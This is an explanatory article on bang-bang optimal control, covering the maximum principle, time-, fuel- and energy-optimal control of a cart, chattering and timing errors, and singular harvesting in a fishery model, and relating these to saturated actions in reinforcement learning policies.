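# Bang-bang optimal control and saturated actions in reinforcement learning agents

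## Control limits, the maximum principle and learned policies

Bang-bang control steers a system by keeping the control input at its upper or lower limit and switching between the two, as a thermostat does when it runs a furnace at full heat or not at all. Optimal control theory, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system over time, shows that bang-bang control is optimal for a large class of problems, chiefly those where the input enters both the equations of motion and the objective linearly. Reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that improve their behaviour by trial and error against a numerical reward, often arrive at the same kind of control. Simulated robots, for example, drive their joints with full force one way and then the other, although their designers allowed every value in between. This is sometimes the best response to the reward the designers wrote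 and sometimes a product of how the agent learns.

### A motor and its limits

In a simple control problem, an electric motor has to turn a shaft to a given angle. The *state* s is the set of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines everything that happens next. Here, those numbers are the angle and speed of the shaft. The *action* a is the voltage, scaled so that a = 1 is full voltage forwards and a = −1 is full voltage backwards. The power supply can't deliver more than full voltage, so a must stay between −1 and 1. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes. The angle changes at a rate equal to the speed, and the speed changes at a rate of −k × speed + b × a, where k represents friction and b represents the strength of the motor. The *objective* is a single number that scores a whole run, such as the time the shaft takes to come to rest at the target.

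An early and cheap way to control such a motor was a relay that could apply only full voltage. As Hemesath (1964) describes in *On the Determination of Time Optimal Controls for Linear Stationary Systems*, the relay applies voltage in the direction that reduces the error and reverses it when the error changes sign. By then the shaft is moving fast, so it overshoots. Without damping, it swings around the target forever with constant amplitude. Damping makes the swings smaller and more frequent. Reversing the relay slightly before the error reaches zero shortens the settling time. Engineers still had to work out exactly when the relay should reverse and whether a controller that could also apply intermediate voltages would do any better.

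To answer them in general, write the dynamics as

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a, with −1 ≤ a ≤ 1.

Here f describes how the system behaves when no action is applied, and g describes how strongly, and in which direction, the action pushes each part of the state. Both may be complicated functions of the state, but the action may appear only to the first power. The motor fits this form because voltage adds to the shaft's acceleration in direct proportion. The objective is to maximize the total of r(s) − c(a) from time 0 to time T, where r(s) is a reward for being in a good state and c(a) is a penalty for using the action. A minimum-time problem also fits, with a reward of −1 per second until the shaft reaches its target and no penalty on the action.

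### Pontryagin's maximum principle

Choosing an action is difficult because it earns reward now and also changes every later state. Pontryagin's maximum principle accounts for the later effects through the *costate* p(t), the marginal value, along the optimal path, of a small change in the state at time t. The costate has one component for each state variable. In the motor example, one component measures how much the total reward would rise if the shaft were turning slightly faster at that moment. This component is positive while extra speed helps and negative once the shaft needs to slow down.

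With this price the immediate and the delayed effects of an action fit into one quantity, the *Hamiltonian*:

H(s, a, p) = r(s) − c(a) + p · (f(s) + g(s)a).

The first two terms are the reward collected at this instant. The last term is the rate at which the state is changing, valued at the price p. The maximum principle states that along an optimal path the optimal action a\* maximizes the Hamiltonian at each moment:

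H(s\*, a\*, p\*) ≥ H(s\*, a, p\*) for every allowed action a.

The costate satisfies dp/dt = −∂H/∂s. If the final state is free and nothing after time T counts, p is zero at time T, because a change in the state at that point no longer affects the objective. The principle replaces a search over all possible functions of time with the choice of a single number at each instant. However, the state is known at the start of the run while the condition on the costate applies at the end, so the state and costate equations have to be solved together, which is hard in most practical problems.

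The principle is also only a necessary condition for optimality. A control that satisfies it need not be optimal, and an optimal control may not exist. Liberzon's textbook *Calculus of Variations and Optimal Control* illustrates the problem of existence with Perron's paradox. Suppose N is the largest positive integer. If N were not 1, N² would be larger, a contradiction, so N must be 1. The argument correctly shows that a largest positive integer would have to be 1, but no such integer exists.

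### How the cost on the action shapes the optimum

The Hamiltonian depends on the action a only through φa − c(a), where φ = p · g(s) is the *switching function*. It measures the value of one more unit of action through its effect on the state. At each moment, the optimal action maximizes φa − c(a) over the range from −1 to 1. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) works through three common choices of c, and in each case the shape of φa − c(a) determines the optimal action.

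With no action cost, the function is φa, a straight line in the action a. A sloping line on an interval is highest at one end, so the optimal action is 1 when φ is positive and −1 when φ is negative, however close φ is to zero. This is bang-bang control. The exception is a singular arc, where φ stays at zero for a stretch of time. The line is then flat, so its slope no longer determines the action.

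With a cost of |a|, the function consists of two straight pieces that meet at a = 0, with slope φ + 1 to the left and φ − 1 to the right. If φ lies between −1 and 1, the function rises up to zero and falls after it, so the best action is 0. If φ is above 1, both pieces slope upwards and the best action is 1; if φ is below −1, both slope downwards and the best action is −1. (At exactly 1 or −1, one piece is flat, and the rule again doesn't determine the best action.) This is called *bang-off-bang* control because the action is either at one of the limits or at zero. Engineers associate the cost |a| with fuel. Ladd and Friedland, in *Minimum fuel control of a second order linear process*, define minimum-fuel control as minimizing the time integral of the control's magnitude under a limit on that magnitude.

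With a penalty of a², the function φa − a² is a parabola that peaks at a = φ/2. A small action adds almost no penalty, but each further increase adds more, so the optimal action is moderate and changes smoothly with φ while φ is between −2 and 2. Beyond those values, the peak lies outside the allowed range, and the best allowed action is the limit nearer the peak.

The table below applies the three rules to the same values of φ. In a real problem, φ would change with the cost function, because a different cost function leads to a different path and different costates along it.

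| Switching function φ | Best action, no cost | Best action, cost equal to the size of a | Best action, cost a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A cost on the action therefore produces moderate actions only if it is curved in the action. *Implementation and acceleration of optimal control for systems biology* gives an example with an action u between 0 and 2, dynamics dx/dt = γx + u, and an objective that adds up ax² − bu over time. Because the cost bu is linear in u, the optimal control remains bang-bang and the cost only moves the switching threshold. The action is 2 when the costate exceeds b and 0 when the costate is below b. The curvature of the reward ax² in the state doesn't change this, because only the objective's dependence on the action matters.

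If the quadratic cost has a weight w, as in wa², the top of the parabola moves to φ/(2w), and the action reaches its limit when |φ| reaches 2w. A very small w therefore makes the control close to bang-bang, with a short ramp in place of each jump.

### From relay controllers to a general theorem

Engineers suspected the bang-bang result before anyone proved it in general. According to Hemesath, Hopkin and McDonald gave heuristic arguments around 1950 for systems with two state variables, such as the motor. They argued that the error vanishes in the least time when the input takes only its extreme values and reverses at a critical boundary. Hemesath credits the first rigorous proof for a fairly general class of systems to Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross (1956), in *On the "bang-bang" control problem*.

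Bellman and colleagues studied a linear system, dz/dt = Az + f, where each component of the control f must stay between −1 and 1. They assumed that the system returns to rest when left alone, and asked which f brings it to rest fastest. In the version of their paper that the RAND Corporation issued in 1955, they proved that a fastest control exists whose components are always at 1 or −1. They also proved that if the characteristic roots of A are real, distinct and negative, so that the undisturbed system decays without oscillating, each component needs to change sign at most n − 1 times, where n is the number of state variables. Hemesath states the same bound for roots that are real and at most zero, which covers the motor with friction. The motor's relay therefore needs to reverse at most once, and intermediate voltages would not bring it to rest any faster.

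Pesch and Plail (2012), in *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control*, trace the maximum principle to a military problem that both superpowers were studying, how to steer an aircraft to an interception in minimum time. Magnus Hestenes at RAND had written down an early form of the principle by 1950, but he worked in the tradition of the calculus of variations and assumed that the control ranged over an open set, which does not include its boundary. This excluded the cases in which the best control is at a limit. Pontryagin's group at the Steklov Institute in Moscow, which met with members of the Soviet air force in 1955, allowed closed sets. Pontryagin published the principle with Vladimir Boltyanskii and Revaz Gamkrelidze in 1956, at first as a sufficient condition for optimality, which was wrong in general. Gamkrelidze proved it necessary and sufficient for linear problems,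 and in 1958 Boltyanskii showed that in the general case it is only necessary.

The American mathematician Joseph LaSalle extended the linear theory to systems whose coefficients change over time, and gave the result its usual name in *The 'bang-bang' principle* (1960). Textbooks now distinguish two versions. In the stronger one, as Liberzon presents it, every time-optimal control of a linear system is bang-bang if each input alone can steer the whole system. In the weaker version, which doesn't need this condition, if a linear system can reach a state with some allowed control, it can reach that state in the same time with a bang-bang control. A bang-bang optimum is then always available, but other optima may exist that are not bang-bang.

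### How a reinforcement learning agent differs

All of this assumes that someone knows f, g and r and can calculate with them. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts with none of them. It observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and a new state, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Some algorithms also learn a model of the dynamics from these data, but many do not use one.

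The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps the observed state to an action, and is now usually a neural network. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, and the *return* is the total reward the policy collects in it. The return is usually discounted, which means that a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected return. Many algorithms also train a second network, the *critic*, which estimates the expected return from taking an action in a state. The slope of the critic with respect to the action then plays roughly the role of the switching function, because it shows which direction of change in the action would raise the estimated return. If the critic is nearly linear in the action over the allowed range, its maximum lies at a limit for the same reason as before.

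Most policies for continuous actions are deliberately random so that the agent tries different actions. The network typically outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian (a bell curve), and the agent draws its action from that distribution. A sample can exceed the motor's limits, so programmers either clip it to the allowed range or pass it through tanh, an S-shaped function that maps every number to between −1 and 1.

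Clipping and the tanh function both affect how often an action ends up at a limit. With a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about a third of the samples exceed 1, and clipping sets them all to 1. The tanh function never reaches the limit, but it maps 3 to 0.995, which for a motor is practically full voltage. It is also nearly flat there, so moderate changes in the network's output hardly alter the action.

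Learned policies also act in discrete time, picking an action, holding it for a fraction of a second and then picking again. The maximum principle does not carry over to this setting without further assumptions. Seyde and colleagues point out that a standard discrete-time version requires a convex set of actions, one that contains every point between any two of its members, and the set {−1, 1} is not convex. They found the time steps in their own experiments short enough for the continuous theory to be a good approximation. Even so, a policy cannot switch actions partway through a step. If the ideal moment to reverse the motor from 1 to −1 falls three tenths of the way through a step, holding a = −0.4 for that whole step delivers the same average push. A moderate action may therefore appear at the switch even when the continuous optimum has none.

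The theory therefore describes the best policy for a given reward, and a trained policy may or may not be close to it. Seyde and colleagues found in experiments that Gaussian policies often settled on extreme actions, but an agent can also reach the control limits when the optimal action lies between them.

### Saturation, switching and jitter

Descriptions of learned controllers often conflate three properties of the action signal. *Saturation* means that the action stays at a limit of its range, whether or not it ever moves to the other limit. *Switching* is an abrupt change from one held level to another. *Jitter* is rapid back-and-forth change of any size. Each can occur without the others, as these signals over six time steps show, again with limits of −1 and 1.

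| Action signal | Saturation | Switching | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | yes | no | no |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | no | yes | no |
| 0.10, 0.14, 0.09, 0.13, 0.10, 0.15 | no | no | yes |
| 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 | yes | yes | no |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | yes | yes | yes |

Only the last two signals are bang-bang. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one property may not affect another. For instance, a penalty on the difference between consecutive actions is zero for the first signal, in which the motor runs at full voltage throughout. The distinction also helps in judging whether a policy is optimal. For a motor that must come to rest at its target in the least time, the theory allows one reversal, as in the fourth signal. A policy that produces the fifth signal on the way to the target takes longer than necessary, even though all its actions are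 at a limit.

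## A cart that must stop in the least time

A cart on a frictionless track is the standard example of minimum-time control. A motor pushes the cart with any force between full thrust forwards and full thrust backwards, and the task is to bring it to rest at a marked point as soon as possible. Let x be the cart's position relative to the mark, v its velocity and u the action, which is the usual letter for it in control textbooks. In units where full thrust changes the velocity by 1 every second, the dynamics are

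dx/dt = v, dv/dt = u, with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

This system is the motor and shaft without the friction. Engineers call it the *double integrator* because adding up the action over time gives the velocity, and adding up the velocity gives the position. Rao and Bernstein (2001) mention the rotation of a spacecraft about one axis and the motion of a rotary crane as real examples.

The answer is easy to guess. In *Lecture 3* of an MIT robotics course, Tedrake (2009) asked his students how to push a brick across ice so that it stops at a given point as soon as possible. With his prompting, they answered that they would accelerate fully up to some critical point and then brake fully. The maximum principle confirms the guess and gives the critical point for every starting state.

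### Why one switch is enough

The objective is a reward of −1 per second until the cart is at rest on its mark. The costate has two components, p₁ for position and p₂ for velocity, so the Hamiltonian is

H = −1 + p₁v + p₂u.

Only the last term contains the action, so p₂ is the switching function and its sign decides the best action. The costate equations show how it moves:

dp₁/dt = −∂H/∂x = 0 and dp₂/dt = −∂H/∂v = −p₁.

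So p₁ is a constant, and p₂ is a straight line in time with slope −p₁. A straight line crosses zero at most once, unless it is zero everywhere. *Calculus of Variations and Optimal Control* rules that case out with another condition of the maximum principle, which requires H to equal zero all along the optimal path when the finishing time is free. If p₂ were always zero, p₁ would be zero too, and H would be −1, which violates this condition. The optimal action is therefore always at a limit, and it switches at most once.

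Suppose the cart starts at rest at x = −1, one unit short of the mark. If it applies full thrust for t seconds and then full braking for t seconds, it covers t²/2 in each phase and t² in total. To cover one unit, it needs 1 second of thrust and 1 second of braking, or 2 seconds in all.

The maximum principle is only a necessary condition, but a simple argument can check the result here. If the trip takes T seconds, the velocity at time t can't exceed t, because the cart started from rest, or T − t, because it must be able to stop by the end. These two limits form a triangle of area T²/4 that contains the area under the velocity graph, so the cart can travel at most T²/4. Travelling one unit of distance therefore requires T to be at least 2, and only full thrust followed by full braking fills the triangle.

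For this trip the costates are p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 1 − t. Starting 0.01 units closer to the mark would save about 0.01 seconds, and so would starting with a speed of 0.01 towards it. The same extra speed would save half as much time if added after half a second, and none if added at the moment of the switch. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) use the same relationship in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* to train robot policies with a memory. They estimate the costate from the slope of the critic with respect to the observed state, and train the policy's memory to carry that information.

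The costate equals this slope only where the slope exists, and the slope does not exist during the braking phase. A cart that is slightly too fast while braking runs past the mark and has to come back. The time lost grows with the square root of the excess speed, so even a tiny excess adds a disproportionate delay.

### From a schedule to a feedback rule

The schedule "thrust for 1 second, then brake for 1 second" works for only one starting state. A feedback rule gives the right action for every state, so it can also respond when something disturbs the cart.

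To find the rule, consider the states from which full braking brings the cart to rest exactly on the mark. At a positive velocity v, braking takes v seconds and covers v²/2, so the cart must be at x = −v²/2. At a negative velocity the cart approaches from the other side and must be at x = v²/2. One formula covers both cases:

x = −½v|v|.

This is the *switching curve*. With position on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical axis, it consists of two half-parabolas that meet at the origin. The feedback rule is:

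- if x < −½v|v|, apply u = 1;
- if x > −½v|v|, apply u = −1;
- if the cart is on the curve and still moving, brake until it stops.

*Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator* (2019) writes the same boundary as F = 0, where F = x + ½v|v|, so the sign of F determines the action.

The rule also works when the cart starts out moving away from the mark. At x = 1 and v = 1, F is 1.5, so the action is −1. The cart stops after 1 second at x = 1.5, then accelerates back towards the mark under the same action. It reaches the switching curve at 2.22 seconds, where the thrust reverses, and comes to rest at the mark at 3.45 seconds. From any state with F > 0, the minimum time is v + 2√(x + v²/2).

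The cart's optimal action can be written as a rule that uses only the state, which is not always easy to do. As *Calculus of Variations and Optimal Control* points out, the maximum principle in general gives the action as a function of time and of the costate, and the costate can be hard to eliminate. The cart's rule is also discontinuous, since nearly identical states on either side of the switching curve require opposite actions. Tedrake warned his class that this discontinuity would be "a nightmare" for many reinforcement learning algorithms.

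### Putting a price on thrust

No allowed action can complete the trip in less than the minimum time. With a deadline of 1.5 seconds, for example, the triangle argument shows that the cart can travel at most 0.56 units. *Best Approximation Optimal Control for Infeasible Double Integrator and Douglas–Rachford Algorithm* (2026) studies such cases and finds that the control closest to satisfying both the action limits and the task requirements is again bang-bang, with at most one switch.

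With a deadline longer than 2 seconds, many controls complete the trip, and the objective can rank them by total thrust. Without a deadline, no trip uses the least thrust, because a cart that coasts at speed w needs a total thrust of about 2w to start and stop, and a slower trip always uses less. *Fuel-Optimal Control of a Double Integral Plant With Response Time Constraints* (Athans, 1964) therefore minimized fuel with the response time capped at a chosen multiple of the minimum. The 3-second deadline used below is 1.5 times the minimum.

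Neither the cost |u| nor the cost u² depends on position or velocity, so the costate equations stay the same and p₂ is still a straight line. Only the rule that turns p₂ into an action changes, as already worked out for these two costs. The lecture notes for Lehigh University's *ME 433* give the same rules for linear systems with several inputs.

**Minimum fuel.** As p₂ falls along its line, the action is 1, then 0, then −1. If the cart thrusts for t₁ seconds, it reaches speed t₁, coasts, and brakes for another t₁ seconds. It covers a distance of t₁(3 − t₁), which equals 1 when t₁ = (3 − √5)/2 = 0.382. The cart coasts for the 2.236 seconds in between, and the fuel used, ∫|u|dt, is 0.764. Thrust is used only at the two ends of the trip because speed gained early has longer to carry the cart forwards. If the motor had no limit, the cart would reach a speed of 1/3 instantly, coast, and stop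 instantly, using 0.667 units of fuel. The limit on thrust therefore increases fuel use by about 15%.

**Minimum energy.** "Energy" here means ∫u²dt, which for an electric motor is roughly proportional to the heat produced in its windings. The best action is u = p₂/2, which is a straight line in time. The cart must end at rest, so the line falls from a peak A to −A. Over 3 seconds it moves the cart by A × 3²/6, which gives A = 0.667. The fuel is then 1 and the energy 0.444. The action never reaches its limit of 1, but for deadlines between 2 and 2.45 seconds the line would peak above 1, so the optimal action stays at the limit for part of the trip. Rao and Bernstein also give this solution as a feedback rule. With R seconds left, the action is −6x/R² − 4v/R, which at the start of this trip is 6/9, or 0.667.

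| | Minimum time | Minimum fuel | Minimum energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 2 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Action | 1 for 1 s, then −1 for 1 s | 1 for 0.382 s, 0 for 2.236 s, −1 for 0.382 s | falls steadily from 0.667 to −0.667 |
| Top speed | 1 | 0.382 | 0.5 |
| Fuel (total size of u) | 2 | 0.764 | 1 |
| Energy (total of u²) | 2 | 0.764 | 0.444 |
| Share of time at a limit | 100% | 25% | 0% |

With the extra second, thrusting and coasting cuts fuel use by 62%, while an action that follows the straight line cuts energy use by 78%. The fuel-optimal cart has the lowest top speed, but its motor runs at full force whenever it is on. The energy-optimal cart never uses more than two thirds of full force, but it needs 31% more fuel than the fuel-optimal cart.

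The first small delay saves the most fuel. The minimum fuel for a deadline of T seconds is T − √(T² − 4). Extending the deadline from 2 to 2.1 seconds cuts this from 2 to 1.46, so 5% more time saves 27% of the fuel. At 3 seconds, the rate of saving has dropped to 0.34 units of fuel per extra second.

These rates matter when writing a reward, because a reward usually has no deadline. It is more likely to subtract 1 + k|u| per second. The 3-second trip is optimal for such a reward when k is about 2.9, the inverse of 0.34. With k = 0.1, the best trip takes 2.008 seconds, including a 0.18-second coast. A small penalty on thrust therefore removes some thrust around the switch but leaves the motor at full force for most of the trip.

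### The theorem for linear systems

The cart is one case of a general result about linear systems, ds/dt = As + Bu, where s now has n components and u may have several. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Time-optimal control problem* states it for constant matrices A and B and a target at the origin, where the system stays at rest if u = 0. The allowed actions must form a convex polyhedron, such as an interval or a box, that contains u = 0 but not as a corner. The vectors Bw, ABw, …, Aⁿ⁻¹Bw must also be linearly independent for every direction w parallel to an edge of the polyhedron. Under these conditions, a control that brings the system to the target is time-optimal if and only if it satisfies the maximum principle. The optimal control takes values only at the corners of the polyhedron and switches between them a finite number of times.

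The condition on the vectors is a form of *controllability*. When the polyhedron is a box, its edges correspond to the separate inputs, and the condition requires that each input alone can steer the whole system. The cart's only input is thrust, which changes the velocity directly (B) and changes the position through the velocity (AB). B and AB are independent, so thrust alone can steer both position and velocity.

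The theorem describes an optimal control but does not guarantee that one exists. For that, at least one allowed control must reach the target, and the set of allowed actions must be *compact*, which here means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. *Calculus of Variations and Optimal Control* shows why with the simpler system dx/dt = u, which has to move from 0 to 1. If u can be any number, the trip can take any positive time, so there is no shortest time. If u can be any value from 0 up to but not including 1, the trip can take any time longer than 1 second but not 1 second itself, so again there is no shortest time.

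The shape of the set of allowed actions also matters. A puck on ice with one thruster that can point in any direction has a round set of actions, with no corners. The fastest trip still uses full force, but the thruster's direction may change smoothly, so the action need not jump between a few fixed values.

#### Some optimal control or every optimal control

If an input can't steer the whole system, an optimal control may spend time between the limits. Suppose two separate carts, each with its own motor, must both be at rest on their marks as soon as possible. One starts 1 unit away and needs 2 seconds, which sets the minimum time for the pair. The other starts a quarter of a unit away and could finish in 1 second, so its motor can follow the minimum-energy line over the full 2 seconds, with a peak of only 0.375. The pair still finishes in the minimum time, so this control is optimal without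 being bang-bang.

A bang-bang optimum also exists, in which the second cart thrusts for 0.625 seconds, brakes for 1 second and thrusts again for 0.375 seconds. It overshoots its target by 0.14 units, returns, and stops at the same moment as the first cart. This illustrates the weaker version of the bang-bang principle, which is that some optimal control is bang-bang, though not all need be. The costate components for the second cart's position and velocity are both zero, because moving it closer wouldn't reduce the total time. Its switching function is therefore zero throughout, and the maximum principle doesn't determine its action.

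An agent that uses moderate actions isn't necessarily slower than a bang-bang one. The second cart's full-force manoeuvre gains nothing over the gentle one and puts far more strain on the motor.

#### How many switches

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, when the allowed actions form a box, each input switches at most n − 1 times if all the eigenvalues of A are real. The cart has n = 2 and both its eigenvalues are zero, so its input switches at most once.

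If a spring pulls the cart back towards the mark, so that dv/dt = −x + u, the eigenvalues are purely imaginary and p₂ is a sine wave instead of a straight line. It changes sign every π seconds. A cart that starts far from the mark needs several swings to come to rest, and the motor must reverse during each of them.

Dalin, Ovseevich and Margaliot (2025), in *An application of the mean motion problem to time-optimal control*, extend this to larger systems with purely imaginary eigenvalues. They prove that, except in special cases, the number of switches grows at least in proportion to the length of the trip. In one of their examples, a single force drives a pair of springs. If the faster oscillation, with frequency λ, dominates the switching function, a trip of T seconds contains between λT/π and λT/π + 1 switches. A controller that switches many times is therefore not necessarily a bad one,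 although it is for the frictionless cart, where the optimum never has more than one switch.

### What a late switch costs

The feedback rule assumes that the controller has the cart's mass and current state and can switch at any instant. If the switch on the one-unit trip comes 0.05 seconds late, the cart is moving at 1.05 instead of 1 and needs 0.55 units to stop, but it has only 0.45 left. It stops 0.10 units past the mark after 2.1 seconds and needs another 0.64 seconds to return, even if every later switch is perfectly timed. The late switch therefore lengthens the trip from 2 seconds to 2.74.

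If the delay is permanent, for example because the sensor is slow, the later switches are late as well. The cart next stops 0.035 units short of the mark, then 0.021 past it, then 0.017 short. The swings settle at 0.015 units either side of the mark instead of dying out, and the motor keeps reversing at full force about three times a second. The size of this final swing is proportional to the square of the delay.

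An error in the assumed mass makes the cart either overshoot or jitter. If the cart is 10% heavier than the mass used in the rule, it brakes more weakly than planned and overshoots by 0.048 units, and each later swing is 1/21 the size of the one before. If it is 10% lighter, it brakes more strongly than planned and drops back below the switching curve just after the switch. The rule applies thrust there, which pushes the cart over the curve again, so the action flips between 1 and −1 as fast as the hardware allows, averaging −0.9. The cart arrives only about 0.05 seconds later than it could have, but it jitters constantly at full force.

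If the controller can change its action only every 0.3 seconds, the ideal switch at 1 second falls inside a step. The cart is still below the curve at 0.9 seconds, so the feedback rule keeps thrusting until 1.2 seconds and the cart overshoots by 0.44 units. No other choice of switching times would bring it to rest exactly on the mark, because with only the actions 1 and −1, every trip from rest to rest covers a multiple of 0.09 units. With intermediate actions, the cart can stop on the mark in seven steps, or 2.1 seconds, the minimum at this step length. One solution is three steps at 0.926, one at zero and three at −0.926.

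The feedback rule can switch too often even in a simulation with an exact model. The course page *Time-optimal control* simulates the rule from x = 1 and v = 1. The action switches correctly at about 2.2 seconds, but near 3.5 seconds, when the cart is almost at rest on the mark, the action starts switching repeatedly and the simulation slows down severely. Engineers call this chattering, though the word strictly means infinitely many switches in a finite time.

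Rao and Bernstein compared the minimum-time rule with a range of other controllers. They started the cart from 20 states on a circle of radius 5 in position and velocity, and measured the longest time it took to settle within 0.01 of the origin. To reduce chattering, they replaced the jump in the rule with a very steep tanh curve. With the correct mass and no delay, the minimum-time rule was the fastest at 13.9 seconds, while a simple controller that pushes back in proportion to position and velocity took 23.3 seconds. The minimum-time rule chattered significantly when the mass was wrong, and it never settled when they added a measurement delay of between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds. The proportional controller was among the best at coping with delay. The minimum-time rule also failed when they limited how quickly the action could change, except at the loosest limits. Real motors have such limits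 too. Tedrake told his students that bang-bang solutions often work poorly on robots because actuators can't go from full force one way to full force the other within a single time step.

The usual remedy is to plan for less than full braking. *Improved Control Design Methods for Proximate Time-Optimal Servomechanisms* (Salton, Chen and Fu, 2012) describes a controller that the engineer Workman developed and that became popular for moving the heads of hard disk drives. Far from the target, the controller uses full thrust and then brakes along a modified switching curve, which assumes that only a fraction α of the braking force is available, typically between 0.5 and 0.8. Close to the target, it changes to a smooth proportional rule, so the action shrinks with the error instead of jumping between the limits. According to *References*, the reading list for the same course as the simulation,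 textbooks seldom stress chattering, and the needs of the disk drive industry drove much of the research on it.

Ignoring the final smooth phase, α = 0.8 lengthens the one-unit trip from 2 seconds to 2.12, and α = 0.5 lengthens it to 2.45. The slower plan leaves some *control authority*, the unused actuator range available for correcting errors. Racing drones involve the same trade-off between speed and reserve. With α = 0.8, a cart that switches 0.05 seconds late can still stop on its mark by braking at 97% of full force instead of the planned 80%. It arrives after 2.01 seconds, whereas a cart that planned to brake at full force overshoots after the same delay and takes 2.74 seconds.

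Salton and colleagues wanted to recover the time lost to this caution. One of their designs adds damping as the system nears its target, so α can be close to 1 without the overshoot that the original controller would produce. In their experiments, this practically eliminated the loss of speed. But an α close to 1 leaves little spare braking force, so the controller could again do little to correct a late switch far from the target.

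## A fishery and Fuller's problem: linear objectives without a simple switch

The cart's motor reversed at most once because its switching function was a straight line in time. Some other problems are also linear in the action but have no such simple solution. In a standard model of a fishery, the switching function reaches zero and stays there, and the best action then lies between its extremes. In Fuller's problem, which gives the same cart a different objective, the switching function changes sign infinitely many times before the cart comes to rest.

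### Harvesting a fish stock

Let x be the size of a fish stock in tonnes and h the harvest in tonnes per year. The stock changes at the rate

dx/dt = F(x) − h, with F(x) = rx(1 − x/K) and 0 ≤ h ≤ h_max.

Here r is the growth rate of a very small stock, K is the size at which an unfished stock stops growing, and h_max is the most the fleet can catch. Growth is fastest at K/2, because a small stock has few fish to reproduce and a large one runs short of food.

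Suppose that one owner controls the fishery, fishing costs nothing and every tonne sells for the same price, taken as 1. The owner discounts future income at a rate δ, so a tonne sold t years from now counts as e^(−δt). The objective is to maximize ∫e^(−δt)h dt, which is linear in h. The Hamiltonian is

H = e^(−δt)h + p(F(x) − h),

where the costate p is the value of one more tonne left in the sea. The switching function is therefore φ = e^(−δt) − p, the value of a tonne sold now minus its value in the sea. If φ is positive, the fleet should catch as much as it can. If φ is negative, it should stay in port.

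On a singular arc φ is zero for a stretch of time, so p must equal e^(−δt) throughout and fall at the rate δ. The costate equation, dp/dt = −pF′(x), makes p fall at the rate F′(x). Both can hold only if

F′(x\*) = δ.

The left side is the extra growth per year from one more tonne of fish, and the right side is the return on money. The two are equal at only one stock size, x\* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r), and keeping the stock there requires a harvest equal to its growth, h\* = F(x\*).

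With r = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and K = 100,000 tonnes, x\* is 45,000 tonnes and the yearly harvest is 12,375. The largest sustainable yearly harvest is 12,500 tonnes, at a stock of 50,000. Reducing the stock from 50,000 to 45,000 gives the owner 5,000 extra tonnes to sell once but lowers the yearly harvest by 125 tonnes. At a discount rate of 5%, that yearly loss is equivalent to losing 2,500 tonnes today, so the reduction is worthwhile. A further reduction to 40,000 would give the owner another 5,000 tonnes but lower the yearly harvest by another 375, equivalent to losing 7,500 tonnes today, so it would not be worthwhile.

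### Why the best plan heads straight for the target

The singular condition gives the target but does not show how to reach it, or even that reaching it is worthwhile. Guiver and Opmeer (2025), in *Determination of singular control in the optimal management of natural resources*, rewrite objectives of this kind so that the action disappears. In the present case, replacing h with F(x) − dx/dt and integrating by parts gives

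∫e^(−δt)h dt = x(0) + ∫e^(−δt)(F(x) − δx) dt.

The starting stock x(0) is fixed, so the owner only has to make F(x) − δx as large as possible at every moment. This expression peaks only at x\* and is lower by (r/K)(x − x\*)² at any other stock x. The best plan therefore reaches x\* as fast as possible and stays there.

If the fleet can catch 30,000 tonnes a year, fishing at that limit brings an unfished stock of 100,000 tonnes down to 45,000 in 2.7 years. The harvest then drops to 12,375 tonnes a year. If earlier overfishing has left only 10,000 tonnes, the fleet should catch nothing for four years and then start at 12,375 tonnes a year. Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, describe the same policy and call it drastic, since it would shut an overfished fishery completely until the stock recovers. The harvest is either zero or the maximum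 whenever the stock is away from its target, but the target is a moderate 45% of the unfished stock.

These plans assume that the owner cares about the indefinite future. If the objective stops at a fixed date and leftover fish have no value, the fleet should return to full capacity shortly before the end. Guiver and Opmeer computed such plans over ten time units for a stock that also gains fish by migration. Whether the stock started at 0.4 or 0.8 of K, the fishing effort began at a limit, moved to a moderate level and ended at a limit. The moderate level varied over time because the migration did. In a second example, with inshore and offshore stocks, one of the two fleets generally reached its moderate level while the other was still at a limit.

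The moderate harvest is optimal, but rapid switching yields almost as much. Suppose the fleet catches fish at a rate of 30,000 tonnes a year for about five months of each year and stays in port for the rest. The stock then swings by about 7,300 tonnes around its target. By the formula above, these swings reduce the average harvest by about 22 tonnes a year, or 0.2%. Halving the length of each cycle would cut this loss to a quarter.

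A singular stretch also makes the problem harder to solve on a computer. According to *Solving Singular Control Problems in Mathematical Biology, Using PASA* (2020), a standard method for computing optimal controls does not converge on the fishery problem when the optimal harvest includes one. The paper adds a penalty on the harvest's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls, and presents numerical evidence that the computed harvest then converges to the exact one.

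### Testing whether a singular arc can be optimal

The condition F′(x) = δ identifies a stock level where small changes in the stock have no first-order effect on the payoff. The payoff there could be at a maximum or a minimum, and the *generalized Legendre–Clebsch condition* rules out the minima.

In the fishery, the test amounts to catching one extra tonne now and one tonne less a week later, or the reverse. The first change keeps the stock slightly below x\* for a week and the second keeps it slightly above, after which the stock returns to where it would have been. A singular arc passes the test if neither change improves the objective. With the growth curve used here, both make it worse, because F(x) − δx is lower on either side of x\*. Some populations grow disproportionately faster as they become denser, for example because scattered animals struggle to find mates. Their growth curve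 bends upwards at low density, and a stock level there that satisfies F′(x) = δ fails the test. Both changes would improve the objective, so the owner should move the stock away from that level.

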